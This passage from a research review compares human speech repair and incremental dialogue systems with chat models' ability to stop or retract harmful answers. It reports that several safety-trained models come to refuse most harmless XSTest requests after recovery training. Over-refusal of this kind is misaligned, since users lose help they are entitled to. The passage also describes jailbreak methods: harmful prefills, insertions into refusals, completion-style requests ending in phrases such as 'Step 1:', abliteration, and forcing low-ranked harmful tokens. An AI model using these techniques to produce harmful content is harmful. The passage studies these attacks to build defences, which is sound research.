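Burgess and Nozari used the same idea to explain the correction. Their model produces whichever word is most active at step 20, keeps processing, and compares the words' activation again at step 25. If a different word is now most active, it produces that word as the correction. This can work because activation is noisy, and extra time usually lets the right word become more active than a wrong one. The correction is then available without a new search, which would explain repairs that follow the cutoff with no pause.

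The second look corrected 76% of the model's errors but also replaced 1.8% of its correct words. The model gets about 2% of words wrong, so in 10,000 words it would fix about 152 of around 200 errors and spoil about 176 correct words. Burgess and Nozari therefore let the model change a word only when conflict was above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.25, it corrected 62% of errors and spoiled 0.7% of correct words, so in 10,000 words it would fix about 124 and spoil about 69. The 62% correction rate is within the 50–65% they report for human speakers.

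The simple version did not match how people's correction rates vary with position in a sentence. In an earlier experiment, people described cartoons of a haunted hotel in sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". They made more errors on the second object than on the first, and corrected a larger share of those errors. The model corrected 62% of errors on the first object and 59% on the second. To capture the human pattern, Burgess and Nozari added a control loop that tracks recent conflict and boosts the input for words in positions that have caused trouble. People seem to check more carefully where they have learned to expect mistakes.

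Nooteboom and Quené's results fit the idea that corrections come from words that are already active. They had primed their speakers to swap two sounds, which made both the error and the correct word highly active. Speakers typically broke off within 188 ms after these primed errors, compared with 467 ms after other errors. In 35 of the 233 primed errors caught early, the correction followed without a pause. When speakers caught an error late, they were less likely to replace it with the correct word, as expected if the correct word's activation had faded by then.

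Researchers still disagree about whether speakers use comprehension to monitor their inner speech. In *Perceptual uniqueness point effects in monitoring internal speech*, Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt (2007) had people search their inner speech for particular sounds. Their performance depended on the point at which a listener could tell the word apart from all others. The same people showed no such effect when they named pictures, which suggests that they were using comprehension to inspect the inner word. Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that the effect could also arise from how predictable each sound is, and that the participants were not speaking aloud. In *A comprehension- or a production-based monitor?*, Nozari argues that the model Roelofs defends is not really comprehension-based.

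The conflict theory covers only the choice of words and sounds. Like a check on word forms, it does not explain how a speaker can confidently produce the planned word and then notice that it was ambiguous or tactless. Speakers probably use several checks, including a fast one on competing words and a slower one on what the utterance will mean to someone else.

### What stays with the listener

A correction has to change the listener's understanding as well as the speaker's sentence, and it does so imperfectly. Some of the evidence comes from sentences that contain no mistake but that readers misinterpret at first. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) uses examples such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers at first think the man hunted the deer. At "ran" they have to revise this, because the deer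 is running and the sentence doesn't specify what the man was hunting.

Researchers had generally assumed that readers either repair the first interpretation completely or fail to understand the sentence. Christianson and colleagues found that readers often keep the first interpretation, working out that the deer ran but still believing that the man hunted it. The team concludes that people do not always aim for a perfect analysis and may settle for a "good enough" one.

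A misinterpretation could linger because readers never build the correct structure, or because they build it without fully erasing the first one. Slattery and colleagues (2013) tracked readers' eye movements to test these explanations, and they attribute the lingering interpretation to competition between the two structures. If so, rereading and revising would not be enough to remove an early misunderstanding, because the reader holds the right and wrong analyses at the same time.

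Readers of such sentences correct their own misreading, whereas in a speech repair the speaker openly replaces a word. Lau and Ferreira (2005), in *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*, found that the replaced word still influences listeners, even though they have been told to discard it. An invented example of the kind of sentence they studied is "The girl chosen, uh, selected for the part celebrated." On its own, "selected" is ambiguous, and a listener may first think that the girl selected something. "Chosen" can only mean that somebody chose her. People were more likely to accept such a sentence as grammatical when the discarded verb pointed to the right structure in this way.

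A verb that the speaker had replaced could also mislead listeners. In "The girl chosen, uh, selected the right answer", the corrected sentence is simple, but "chosen" points to the wrong structure. People were more likely to reject sentences like this as ungrammatical. They were judging grammar, so the result doesn't establish that listeners also keep believing a fact that a speaker has taken back.

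Ferreira, Lau and Bailey (2004) call the mechanism behind such effects overlay. The listener places the new verb's structure on top of the old verb's structure without first deleting the old one. If the new verb leaves a choice open, as "selected" does, the retracted word can still influence the listener's interpretation. The old structure does no harm when it agrees with the new one or when the new verb allows only one interpretation.

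## Comparing speakers, dialogue systems and chat models

Listeners may hold on to words that a speaker has taken back, so correcting a mistake aloud is worse than catching it before saying it. Engineers ran into the same problem when they built dialogue systems that respond before the user has finished a sentence. Such a system acts on guesses, and a guess may turn out to be wrong after the system has already said or shown something. The terms these engineers developed also help describe what a chat model can and can't take back.

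### Add, revoke and commit

*A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes a dialogue system as a network of modules. One module turns sound into words, another works out what the words mean, and others choose a reply and speak it. The modules exchange pieces of information called incremental units, such as a single recognised word. A module can add a unit so that other modules can start working with it, then revoke the unit if new evidence counts against it. It can also commit to the unit, guaranteeing never to revoke it.

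Suppose a user is saying "forty". After the first part of the word, the speech recogniser's best guess is "four", so it adds that. When more sound arrives, it revokes "four" and adds "forty". Other modules may already be using "four", so each unit is linked to the units it depends on. When a module revokes a unit, the other modules follow these links and revoke everything that depended on it.

Schlangen and Skantze built a system on this model that takes down numbers as a user dictates them. Its recogniser commits to words only after two seconds of silence, but the other modules use them straight away, so the system can react in about 200 ms. Typical systems that wait for a pause take at least 750 ms. Once the system has spoken, it has to commit to what it said. In these terms, an ordinary chat model adds each token and commits to it in the same step.

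The difficult case is when a module revokes a unit after the system has acted on it. In *DIUM*, Buß and Schlangen (2011) work through an example with a travel information system. The recogniser outputs "from Hamburg", and the system highlights Hamburg on the screen as the departure city. The recogniser then revokes "Hamburg". The system clears the city from its records, detects that it has already shown the user something based on the revoked word, and plans an "undo". It removes the highlight at once and says "sorry about that" when it next has a chance to speak.

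Buß and Schlangen considered two simpler solutions. The system could wait until its guesses settle, but avoiding most revisions would take about 800 ms, which is longer than the silence many systems wait for, and some ambiguities last even longer. It could also remove the highlight without comment, but the user may have seen it and may mention it later. A chat service can likewise hold text back, withdraw it or let the model recover within the same response.

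A system can't take back speech the way it can remove a highlight. Skantze and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *Towards Incremental Speech Generation in Dialogue Systems*, built a flea-market shopkeeper that starts with fillers such as "eh" while it works out a reply. If the plan changes after only a filler, the system switches to the new plan. If it has already said something that conflicts with the new plan, it adds an editing term. When one user offered 10 crowns, the system began "let's say", broke off with "or, I mean", and said the offer was far too low.

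Ten people compared this system with a version that waited for complete input. The shopkeeper started replying after 0.58 seconds on average instead of 2.84, and users rated it more polite and efficient, though they did not clearly prefer it overall. The comparison shows the benefit of starting early, but doesn't measure how well the repairs worked.

### Labels that can change

Revision is easier for a program that labels words without showing anyone the labels. In "The old man the boat", a reader first takes "man" as a noun and then has to reread it as a verb. Madureira and Schlangen studied whether models built to read whole sentences in both directions could label a sentence as it arrives (*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, 2020). The model runs again each time a word arrives, and the new word can change the labels of earlier ones. Madureira, Kahardipraja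 and Schlangen later set out a method for evaluating when such models revise their labels (*The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, 2023).

Rerunning an ordinary chat model on a longer text would not have this effect. Its attention only reaches backwards, so its activations at "man" are the same whatever comes next. The model can reinterpret the word only in its activations at later tokens. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025) makes the similar point that a language model can't revise its output in response to new input.

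### Openings that another model has already spoken

Some recent voice systems use prefills to avoid a silence before the answer. In *RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026), a small, fast model drafts the first five words, and a larger model continues while the user hears them. If the larger model runs locally, the software places the five words at the start of that model's answer as a literal prefill. If the software reaches the model through a company's API, it adds a note to the prompt that the words have already been spoken.

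A small classifier, the verifier, reads the fast model's activations and decides whether to release each draft. In tests with real speech, human annotators judged 17.5% of the drafts to be bad. The verifier blocked 78.3% of the bad drafts and 18.9% of the good ones, so 5.4% of the drafts it released were bad. The larger model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to repair bad openings with phrases such as "wait, I mean". When a bad draft was released, GPT-4.1 still gave an acceptable answer 63.2% of the time (about 48 of 76 cases).

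This is encouraging evidence that a model can recover from an opening it did not write. But the bad openings were mistakes rather than harmful text, the model had been told to correct them, and GPT-4.1 did not receive them as literal prefills. Without the verifier, the share of low-quality answers rose from 10.9% with three-word openings to 16.6% with seven-word openings, while with the verifier it stayed between 9.8% and 10.9%. Checking the opening before release therefore helped most when the system committed to more words.

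*SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits what a voice agent says before a customer has finished a request. If the customer has asked it to check an order but not yet said why, a model generates four ways the request could continue. The agent can say "I'll pull up the order" because that suits all four. It first prepares the speech privately and waits briefly. If the customer makes a correction during this time, the speech is blocked for the rest of the turn.

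In a test with 72 partial requests, this method produced no early speech that conflicted with the rest of the request. Acting on the single most likely continuation produced suitable early speech slightly more often (8.2% against 6.0%) but also produced some that conflicted.

### A comparison of the three

The table compares people with dialogue systems built to revise their output and with chat models that use ordinary decoding.

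| | Human speakers | Incremental dialogue systems | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check output before it is public | Yes, but often too late to stop the first sound of an error | Yes, if designers include a check | No separate check, unless the provider adds one |
| Can stop mid-phrase | Yes, even inside a word | Yes | Yes, but refusals often come after the sentence |
| Can revoke output | Only before speaking | Only before speaking; a display can be cleared, but the user may have seen it | No, unless developers add a way to withdraw text |
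| Mark a correction | Often, with "uh" or "no, sorry" | If designers include it | Sometimes |
| Have a stable intention to check against | Usually, though it can change midway | Yes, as a stored plan or record of the request | Uncertain |

The original words remain part of a conversation even after a speaker openly corrects them. *Unifying Self- and Other-Repair*, by Ginzburg, Fernández and Schlangen, discusses the example "Peter was, well he was, fired". The speaker has abandoned the first two words, but a listener still needs "Peter" to know who "he" is. In this respect, speech is closer to recovery in place than to withdrawal.

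The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in for chat models. The model that Asvin G. and Lindsey studied seemed to compare its answer with a planned topic only when asked to assess the answer. The request also stays in the context, so the model always has something to check against. A dialogue system, by contrast, has a stored record that its own output can't overwrite, and a rule for what to do when the record and the output conflict.

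### Repairing a ship at sea

Kim and colleagues compare a model in the middle of a harmful sentence to a ship whose crew must repair it while sailing. The philosopher Otto Neurath used this image for human knowledge, because people can replace any belief but must rely on their others while doing so. Kim and colleagues use it to suggest that a sentence has to keep going and that its meaning is hard to change before a natural break. They say human language has a similar constraint.

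Some evidence supports the comparison. Both models and speakers often carry on with a faulty sentence, which keeps it fluent but sacrifices accuracy or safety. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe a wider preference for keeping conversation moving. People carry on as long as nothing seems wrong, and they repair a problem only enough to continue.

The speakers Levelt studied sometimes stopped inside a word to correct themselves. According to Albert and de Ruiter, speakers can interrupt their own turn to correct it, while listeners often wait until the turn is over to raise a problem. A model that refuses at the end of a sentence therefore behaves more like a listener than like a speaker correcting a slip.

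The delay may occur because someone else started the sentence, either the user, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, or whoever supplied the prefill. If so, models should interrupt their own harmful sentences more readily. But the self-correction blind spot suggests the opposite, since models miss errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message.

Speakers and models also fail to correct themselves for different reasons. Speakers often miss their errors, whereas models often detect the harm and comply anyway. Better detection would help speakers, but models also need a stronger link between detecting harm and stopping.

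Speakers are also under time pressure, because if they fall silent they may lose the listener's attention or the chance to continue. Software can pause for any length of time between two tokens without changing the model's next probabilities. Voice systems such as RelayS2S commit early because their designers chose to avoid a delay.

The ship analogy also overstates a chat model's ability to repair its answer and understates its ability to stop. Neurath's sailors can replace old planks, but the model can only add to the text it has already produced. A dialogue system that revises a reply before speaking it is more like the sailors. The sailors also have to stay afloat, whereas a model can end its answer after any token. The analogy describes the pull towards fluent continuation well, but it doesn't explain why a model that could stop fails to do so.

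### Words that signal a correction

Kim and colleagues also found that the last words of an unfinished request can make a model safer. In their test of nine kinds of phrase, requests that ended in "Actually," or "Hypothetically," led to less harm than the same requests written as complete questions. "One way is" and "Step 1:" were among the most effective at drawing out harmful text.

They suggest that "Actually," interrupts the continuation and prompts the model to reassess what came before. Editing terms such as "no" and "sorry" are a parallel in human speech. A model trained on human text could learn that such words often precede a change of direction, so autoregressive consistency would favour changing course after "Actually,".

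This link is only a hypothesis, and the experiment is weak evidence for it. The cue was in the user's request, not the model's answer, so the model was not correcting itself. "Hypothetically," was also safer, although it doesn't signal a correction. Both words may help simply because almost anything can follow them, including a refusal, whereas "one way is" is usually followed by a method. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "Actually," could also have the opposite effect, by presenting a safety rule as the mistake.

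The pattern was also less clear in the closed models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, "Actually," and "Hypothetically," tied for the lowest average harm score, at 0.052. With GPT-4o, "Step 1:" had the lowest score, and "Actually," scored 0.033, in the middle of a range from 0.017 to 0.041.

Researchers could test directly whether editing terms help by stopping a model partway through a harmful answer and inserting an editing term, a neutral filler or nothing. If they do, the model should refuse more often after an editing term than after a filler of the same length. Researchers would also have to compare insertions in the middle of a sentence with insertions at its end, where models are already more likely to refuse.

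### Lessons for design

Designers of voice agents also have to deal with actions that an agent can't take back. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a system can often revise an internal plan without outside effects, but that once it has sent off an operation, it may have to cancel it, compensate for it or ask a person to step in. The same would apply to a chat model that has used a tool, such as email, based on text it later rejects.

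The table lists ideas from speech and dialogue systems that could help chat models stop or repair a harmful answer.

| Design lesson | Tested on models? |
|---|---|
| Check words before releasing them | Tested for answer quality by Mai and Liang |
| Once something triggers a stop, keep it in force | Tested by Huang and colleagues on retail requests, as part of a larger system |
| Let a refusal interrupt a sentence | Tested by Kim and colleagues; training a Llama model to do this clearly helped with only two kinds of phrase |
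| Settle on a decision before answering, then check the answer against it | Partly tested; Ma and colleagues had models decide first, but the later check is untested |
| Have the model write an editing term before it changes course | Untested in this form on harmful answers |
| After withdrawing text, also cancel actions that depended on it | Untested on harmful answers |

Users may also prefer corrections that are marked less clearly. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tiny model on a watch or pair of glasses shows the first four to eight words of an answer and a large model continues. When the opening is wrong, the large model can write "Correction:", change direction with a short linking sentence, or make a joke. The study's 15 participants strongly preferred the linking sentence and the joke.

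Cheng and colleagues still recommend the explicit label when the stakes are high. Their participants judged ordinary answers, where a smooth recovery does little harm. After a harmful or dangerously wrong passage, a smooth change of subject could leave the reader unsure whether the model had retracted it.

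## Training models to refuse partway through an answer

Ordinary safety training contains almost no answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, but researchers can write such answers and train a model on them so that it learns to refuse partway through. This training greatly reduces harmful continuations after openings like those in the training data. It works less consistently on other openings, and some of the trained models also refuse many harmless requests.

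### Splicing a refusal into a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues published the basic method in 2024. Each of their 256 safety examples consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They join the refusal to the first k tokens of the harmful answer and train the model to produce the refusal. The joined text reads oddly because an instruction can break off halfway and continue with "I cannot fulfill your request", without a full stop or anything like a human speaker's "no, sorry" in between.

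The training minimises the loss

L = α · E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the training examples. The first term is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after the harmful opening. If the first word of the refusal has a probability of 2%, it adds 3.9 to the loss, and at 98% it adds only 0.02. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the training doesn't teach the model to write them. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, which discourages it from changing its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They used k = 0, an ordinary refusal, half the time, and otherwise chose k at random between 1 and 100. Many of the breaks therefore fall inside a sentence, where models otherwise tend to put off refusing.

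They applied the recipe to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 harmful tokens then fell from between 42.1% and 57.0% to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The test openings came from different requests than the training openings, but they were the same kind of text and within the same range of lengths, so the result shows only limited transfer.

Two other attacks are a harder test because they don't supply the opening of the answer, so the model has to produce a compliant one itself. GCG adds a computer-optimised string to the request to make such an opening more likely. Recovery training reduced its success rate on the same 330 requests from 36.5% to 18.4%. The second attack varies the settings that control token sampling, and its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Recovery training helped less against these attacks than against prefills.

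The training seemed to have only a small drawback. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older model's, the trained model won 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. Later tests of the same training method found much larger drawbacks.

### A refusal at every position

In the basic recipe, the model practises one switch from harm to refusal each time an example is used. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted it to practise many more each time. They had found that when two Llama 3 chat models refused under attack, the refusal nearly always came within the first five tokens. This was true of 478 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 480 refusals and 441 of the larger model's 443.

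Their method, decoupled refusal training, keeps a loss like Qi and colleagues' first term and adds

−Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position in the harmful answer. At each one, the model learns to give "sorry" a high probability as the next token, whatever harmful text precedes it. A 200-token answer provides 200 examples of switching to a refusal. Yuan and colleagues used 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary ones.

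They tested the method on six attacks, none of which was a plain prefill. One removes the chat markers and rewrites the request as a statement for the model to complete, much like the unfinished requests that Kim and colleagues studied later. Against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with standard safety training, this attack succeeded 95.0% of the time. Qi and colleagues' recipe reduced the rate to 25.0%, and decoupled refusal training reduced it to 4.0%. For an attack that hides the request in a programming task, decoupled refusal training reduced the rate from 86.0% to 21.5%, while the best of the other defences reduced it to 73.0%. People scored the answers, which makes these figures more reliable than keyword counts. The results are good evidence that practising the switch to refusal at many positions helps with attacks the model hasn't seen in training.

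The average score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary instructions fell only slightly after the training, from 81.9 to 81.4. It fell more, from 89.3 to 87.0, when Yuan and colleagues started from the official chat version of the same model, which had already had extensive safety training. These tests consist of ordinary questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

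### Recovering from the worst of 32 openings

Both methods put the harmful text at the start of the answer. The insertion attack described earlier puts it in the middle of a refusal, and Lyu and colleagues designed a training method for that case. The method is based on their theory that autoregressive consistency can sustain harmful text from any position. It borrows from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on the inputs it currently handles worst.

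For each training example, they take the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and insert them at 32 random points in a refusal. Each of the 32 results is a partial answer that ends with the harmful passage. They score each one by

Φ = H − R

The score Φ is H − R, where H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the rest of the harmful passage, and R is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusal openings. For example, a partial answer with H = −0.5 and R = −3.0 has Φ = 2.5, while one with H = −1.0 and R = −1.2 has Φ = 0.2. The model favors continuing the harmful passage over refusing much more strongly in the first case. The method selects the partial answer with the highest score and trains the model to write a complete refusal from there. It repeats the selection throughout training because the highest-scoring position changes as the model improves.

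Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat. Plain training used ordinary refusals. Prefill training used refusals that came after a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues' recipe, except that the opening was always 50 tokens long. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal | Prefill of 50 tokens | Prefill of 100 tokens |
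|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Prefill | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Insertion | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

Insertion training is clearly better when the harmful passage interrupts a refusal. Against prefills, the two methods differ by less than the variation between training runs. This is still a good result for insertion training, because the other method was designed for prefills and insertion training never included a plain prefill. In its examples, at least one token of the refusal always comes before the harmful passage.

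Both methods trained on 50-token passages, and attacks that prefilled 100 tokens succeeded about twice as often as those that prefilled 50. Varying the passage length during training, as Qi and colleagues did, might reduce this gap.

Insertion training also had the advantage inside refusals in two other models, but it did not always match prefill training on prefills. In Gemma-2-9B, 50-token prefills succeeded 18.1% of the time after insertion training and 13.5% after prefill training, and insertion training did worse at all four lengths tested. A developer who expects mainly prefills may therefore do better by training on them directly or mixing the two kinds of example.

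It is unclear how much the search for the worst position contributes, because insertion training differs from prefill training both in where it puts the harmful passage and in selecting the worst of 32 cases. Training on one randomly placed passage per example would separate these effects. If it worked as well, it could replace the search and save compute.

The keyword scoring also favours the trained models, because the training teaches them to refuse in the same stock phrases that it matches. A model that wrote 30 more harmful tokens before apologising would pass. In a separate test that used the standard HarmBench evaluation instead, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% in the original chat model to 2.5% after insertion training. This confirms that safety improved, but the test did not compare insertion training with prefill training. Lyu and colleagues included harmless instructions in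 the training to preserve usefulness, but they report no scores for usefulness or over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

### Phrases the training left out

In what they call abrupt refusal tuning, Kim and colleagues tried to make models refuse unfinished requests immediately, even mid-sentence. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests that ended in "for example", "one way is" or just a comma, and followed each with a refusal. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples with LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

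Among the phrases in the training data, the model clearly improved only on "one way is" and changed little on the others. Among the phrases left out of training, it improved on "Step 1:", but most became somewhat more effective at drawing out harmful text, and the refusals came later. The model improved more on complete questions, which the training did not include, than on unfinished ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating "One way is" as a warning sign because the phrase is distinctive, whereas "for example" appears in all kinds of harmless text. But this doesn't explain why "Step 1:" improved without any training examples. "One way is" and "Step 1:" had been among the most effective phrases before the training, so they may have improved the most because they had the most room to improve. The format may also have limited the transfer, since the training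 examples had labels for the instruction and the response, while the main tests used plain text without chat markers.

With this method, Qwen3-4B refused earlier when it did refuse, but it produced harmful text more often and its writing deteriorated. Kim and colleagues attribute these problems to a clash of styles, because this model tends to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one instead of refusing outright. If they are right, developers should write the recovery examples in the model's own style. A simpler possibility is that training on 1,000 near-identical refusals, with no harmless examples to balance them, damaged the model more generally. Training it on its own reinterpretations of the same requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

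Kim and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning is not enough to prevent harmful completions. Their experiment supports that conclusion for a small set of fixed phrases, but Yuan and colleagues' results count against a broader one. Yuan and colleagues' model resisted requests rewritten for completion 96% of the time, without training on any such requests. It had been trained to switch to a refusal at every position in 3,000 harmful answers, so it had much less opportunity to rely on a particular phrase.

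### Resisting prefills without training on them

A model might also resist prefills because its refusals have become more robust in general, but results for existing defences are mostly discouraging. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* uses prefilling and abliteration to attack defences built to survive harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration edits a model's parameters to remove a pattern associated with refusal. These methods raised attack success from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

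Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try a more general approach. They start from the finding that in many chat models, removing one pattern from the activations is enough to stop refusals. They call such a model fail-open because it complies when one part of its safety mechanism fails. In a fail-closed model, several independent patterns could each produce a refusal, and an attack would have to suppress all of them.

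Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they search for a pattern whose removal stops the model refusing. They then remove that pattern and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token, and train the model to refuse anyway. The removal step is

a′ = a − QQᵀa

where a is the list of activations at one point in the model and the columns of Q span all the patterns found so far. Because the model can't use any of them, it has to develop another way to refuse. On harmless requests nothing is removed, and a second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

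Coalson and Hong also found evidence that recovery examples alone can leave a model dependent on a single refusal pattern. They trained Gemma-2-9B with Qi and colleagues' recipe, then tested it with an attack that scrambles the order of the words in a request. The attack succeeded 82.0% of the time, the same rate as before the training, and reduced activity along the refusal pattern by 96.4%. Restoring the pattern reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random pattern of the same size left it at 80.0%.

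Fail-closed training included no prefills, so prefills test how well it transfers to attacks it wasn't trained on. Coalson and Hong began five models' answers with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant opening. Average attack success fell from 49.6% before training to 21.7% after. It was at most 5.5% for the two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B alone accounts for about 17 percentage points of the 21.7% average.

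The Llama result is especially informative because the same model had become very hard to attack through the request. Six such attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, and removing all ten refusal patterns raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. A model can therefore have several working ways to refuse and still continue a harmful opening. This fits Kwon's finding that a prefill works largely through ordinary continuation. If the opening outweighs the refusal without disabling it, having other ways to refuse won't necessarily help. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may still need training on prefills.

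Their prefill test compares each model only with its original version, so it doesn't show whether fail-closed training is better or worse than training on recovery examples. The test's openings were affirmative phrases that name the request, and Struppek and colleagues found more effective kinds of openings.

### Refusing too much

Coalson and Hong provide the best evidence on the drawbacks of recovery training. They applied their own method and that of Qi and colleagues to the same five models, then tested each one on 50 harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. They also used MT-Bench, which scores the quality of longer conversations from 0 to 10.

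| Model | XSTest requests answered: original | After recovery examples | After fail-closed training | MT-Bench: original | After recovery examples | After fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
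| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

After training on recovery examples, three of the five models refused most of these harmless requests. Gemma-2-9B still answered all of them, but the training did little to make it safer. The six attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time on average, down from 47.5%. Qwen2.5-14B's results were more hopeful, as average attack success fell from 28.5% to 9.0% with no rise in over-refusal, but its conversations became much worse.

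These side effects are far larger than the small AlpacaEval loss that Qi and colleagues reported. The training data may be the reason. It includes plainly harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and ordinary instructions, which it should answer, but nothing in between, so the model can do well by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Testing on ordinary instructions wouldn't reveal the problem. In Coalson and Hong's test, models trained this way still answered at least 95.8% of them.

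Fail-closed training seems to harm helpfulness much less, but the XSTest comparison is partly unfair. The fail-closed training data included 200 other XSTest requests with helpful answers, while Qi and colleagues' recovery training had no such examples. Adding them to recovery training would show how much of its over-refusal comes from their absence. The MT-Bench comparison doesn't have this problem, and fail-closed training did better there on four of the five models.

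Another method combines the two approaches. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues remove the refusal pattern at random layers and positions and train the model to rebuild its refusal. They also include prefills in the training. In Coalson and Hong's tests, this method reduced the average success of attacks through the request to 3.3%, but the models answered only about 60% of the XSTest requests. On the newer Granite-4.1-8B, attack success was 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed training, but the model answered 38% of the XSTest requests and the fail-closed version answered all of them.

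None of these figures measures how often a model breaks off a harmless answer. A model that has learned to say "sorry" after alarming text could abandon a detective story that describes a poisoning or a security report that quotes malicious code. Researchers could measure this by prefilling the start of harmless answers, including an alarming passage in each, and counting how many the model finishes.

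A low harm score can also hide poor answers, because judges usually count evasive or incoherent replies as safe. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores coherence, directness, over-refusal and general knowledge as well as harm. Its defence, aimed mainly at abliteration, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the pattern an attacker would remove, while training the model to keep refusing the harmful ones. It also trains the model to refuse after prefills, as in Qi and colleagues' recipe, but draws a new compliant opening for every request at every training step, which makes particular openings harder to memorise.

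Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using prefilling and four attacks on refusal patterns. INSEP had the best average on a score that combines safety and usefulness. That score covers all five attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the changing prefills.

### Harmful words that stay near the top

A model that nearly always recovers may still rank harmful words among its most likely continuations. Suppose that after a harmful opening the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 97%. The loss for that word is −log 0.97, or about 0.03, however the model divides the other 3%. A harmful word could have a probability of 1% and be the second most likely choice out of tens of thousands. Because the loss is already so low, training does little to reduce that word's probability further.

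Ordinary sampling would choose that word about once in a hundred tries, but someone who runs an open-weight model can choose it every time. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper, describes an attack that picks harmful tokens from the model's 20 most likely at each step, even when a refusal is more probable. The attack extracted harmful content from models trained on recovery examples, because that training had made refusals more probable but left harmful tokens among the top 20.

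The paper proposes a defence called PRESTO, short for "prefill attention stopping". It penalises the model during training for paying attention to the harmful tokens of a prefill, so that those tokens do less to raise the rank of harmful continuations. Against the new attack, PRESTO improved average StrongREJECT scores by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing harmful answers are, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much harmful content remained.

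Kwon's attention experiments support the idea, but blocking a model's access to a prefill often stopped the harm without producing a refusal. PRESTO may have the same weakness. It could also interfere with legitimate prefills, such as the start of a required data format, if the model learns to ignore openings in general. Testing PRESTO on harmless prefills would show whether this happens.

The attack also shows the limits of recovery training for open-weight models, since someone who can choose each token can usually retrain the model as well. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the safety of their recovery-trained model less than that of the original, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it comply with harmful requests.

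## Training models to take text back

When a model recovers without deleting what it has already written, the reader can still use the harmful words, so researchers have also trained models to withdraw text. They have built special tokens that delete a single token, a chosen passage or the whole answer.

### Deleting one token at a time

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave Llama-2-7B a backspace token that deletes the token before it. They wanted to stop small errors from accumulating and did not test safety. To teach the model to use the backspace, they occasionally inserted a random token followed by a backspace into the training text. They also changed the training objective to cover text the model had written.

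On arithmetic problems in unusual number bases, the model could delete wrong digits at the start of an answer, though it didn't always get the answer right afterwards. Its writing scored 0.91 for similarity to human-written web text, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 after ordinary training. Adding the backspace token without the new objective gave a score of 0.84, so the token didn't help by itself.

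When the model produces a backspace, the software also rolls back the model's stored computations. The deleted token leaves the context, and the model has the same probabilities as before the mistake. If w is the chance of writing a wrong token and d is the chance of then deleting it, the chance that a wrong token remains is

w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

This assumes that the model never deletes a correct token and never goes back further than the mistake. With d = 0.5, a slip with a probability of 2% becomes half as likely. A harmful continuation with a probability of 95%, as in the invented example near the start, falls only to about 90%, because the model will probably write the same thing again. Backspacing therefore works much better on accidental slips than on text the model strongly favours. To have a good chance of avoiding the harmful text, the model would have to delete the opening that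 made it likely.

### Starting the answer again

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) applied withdrawal to safety. When the model writes a reset token, the software gives the user only the text that follows it. The withdrawn text stays in the model's context, so the model can take account of what went wrong as it writes the new answer.

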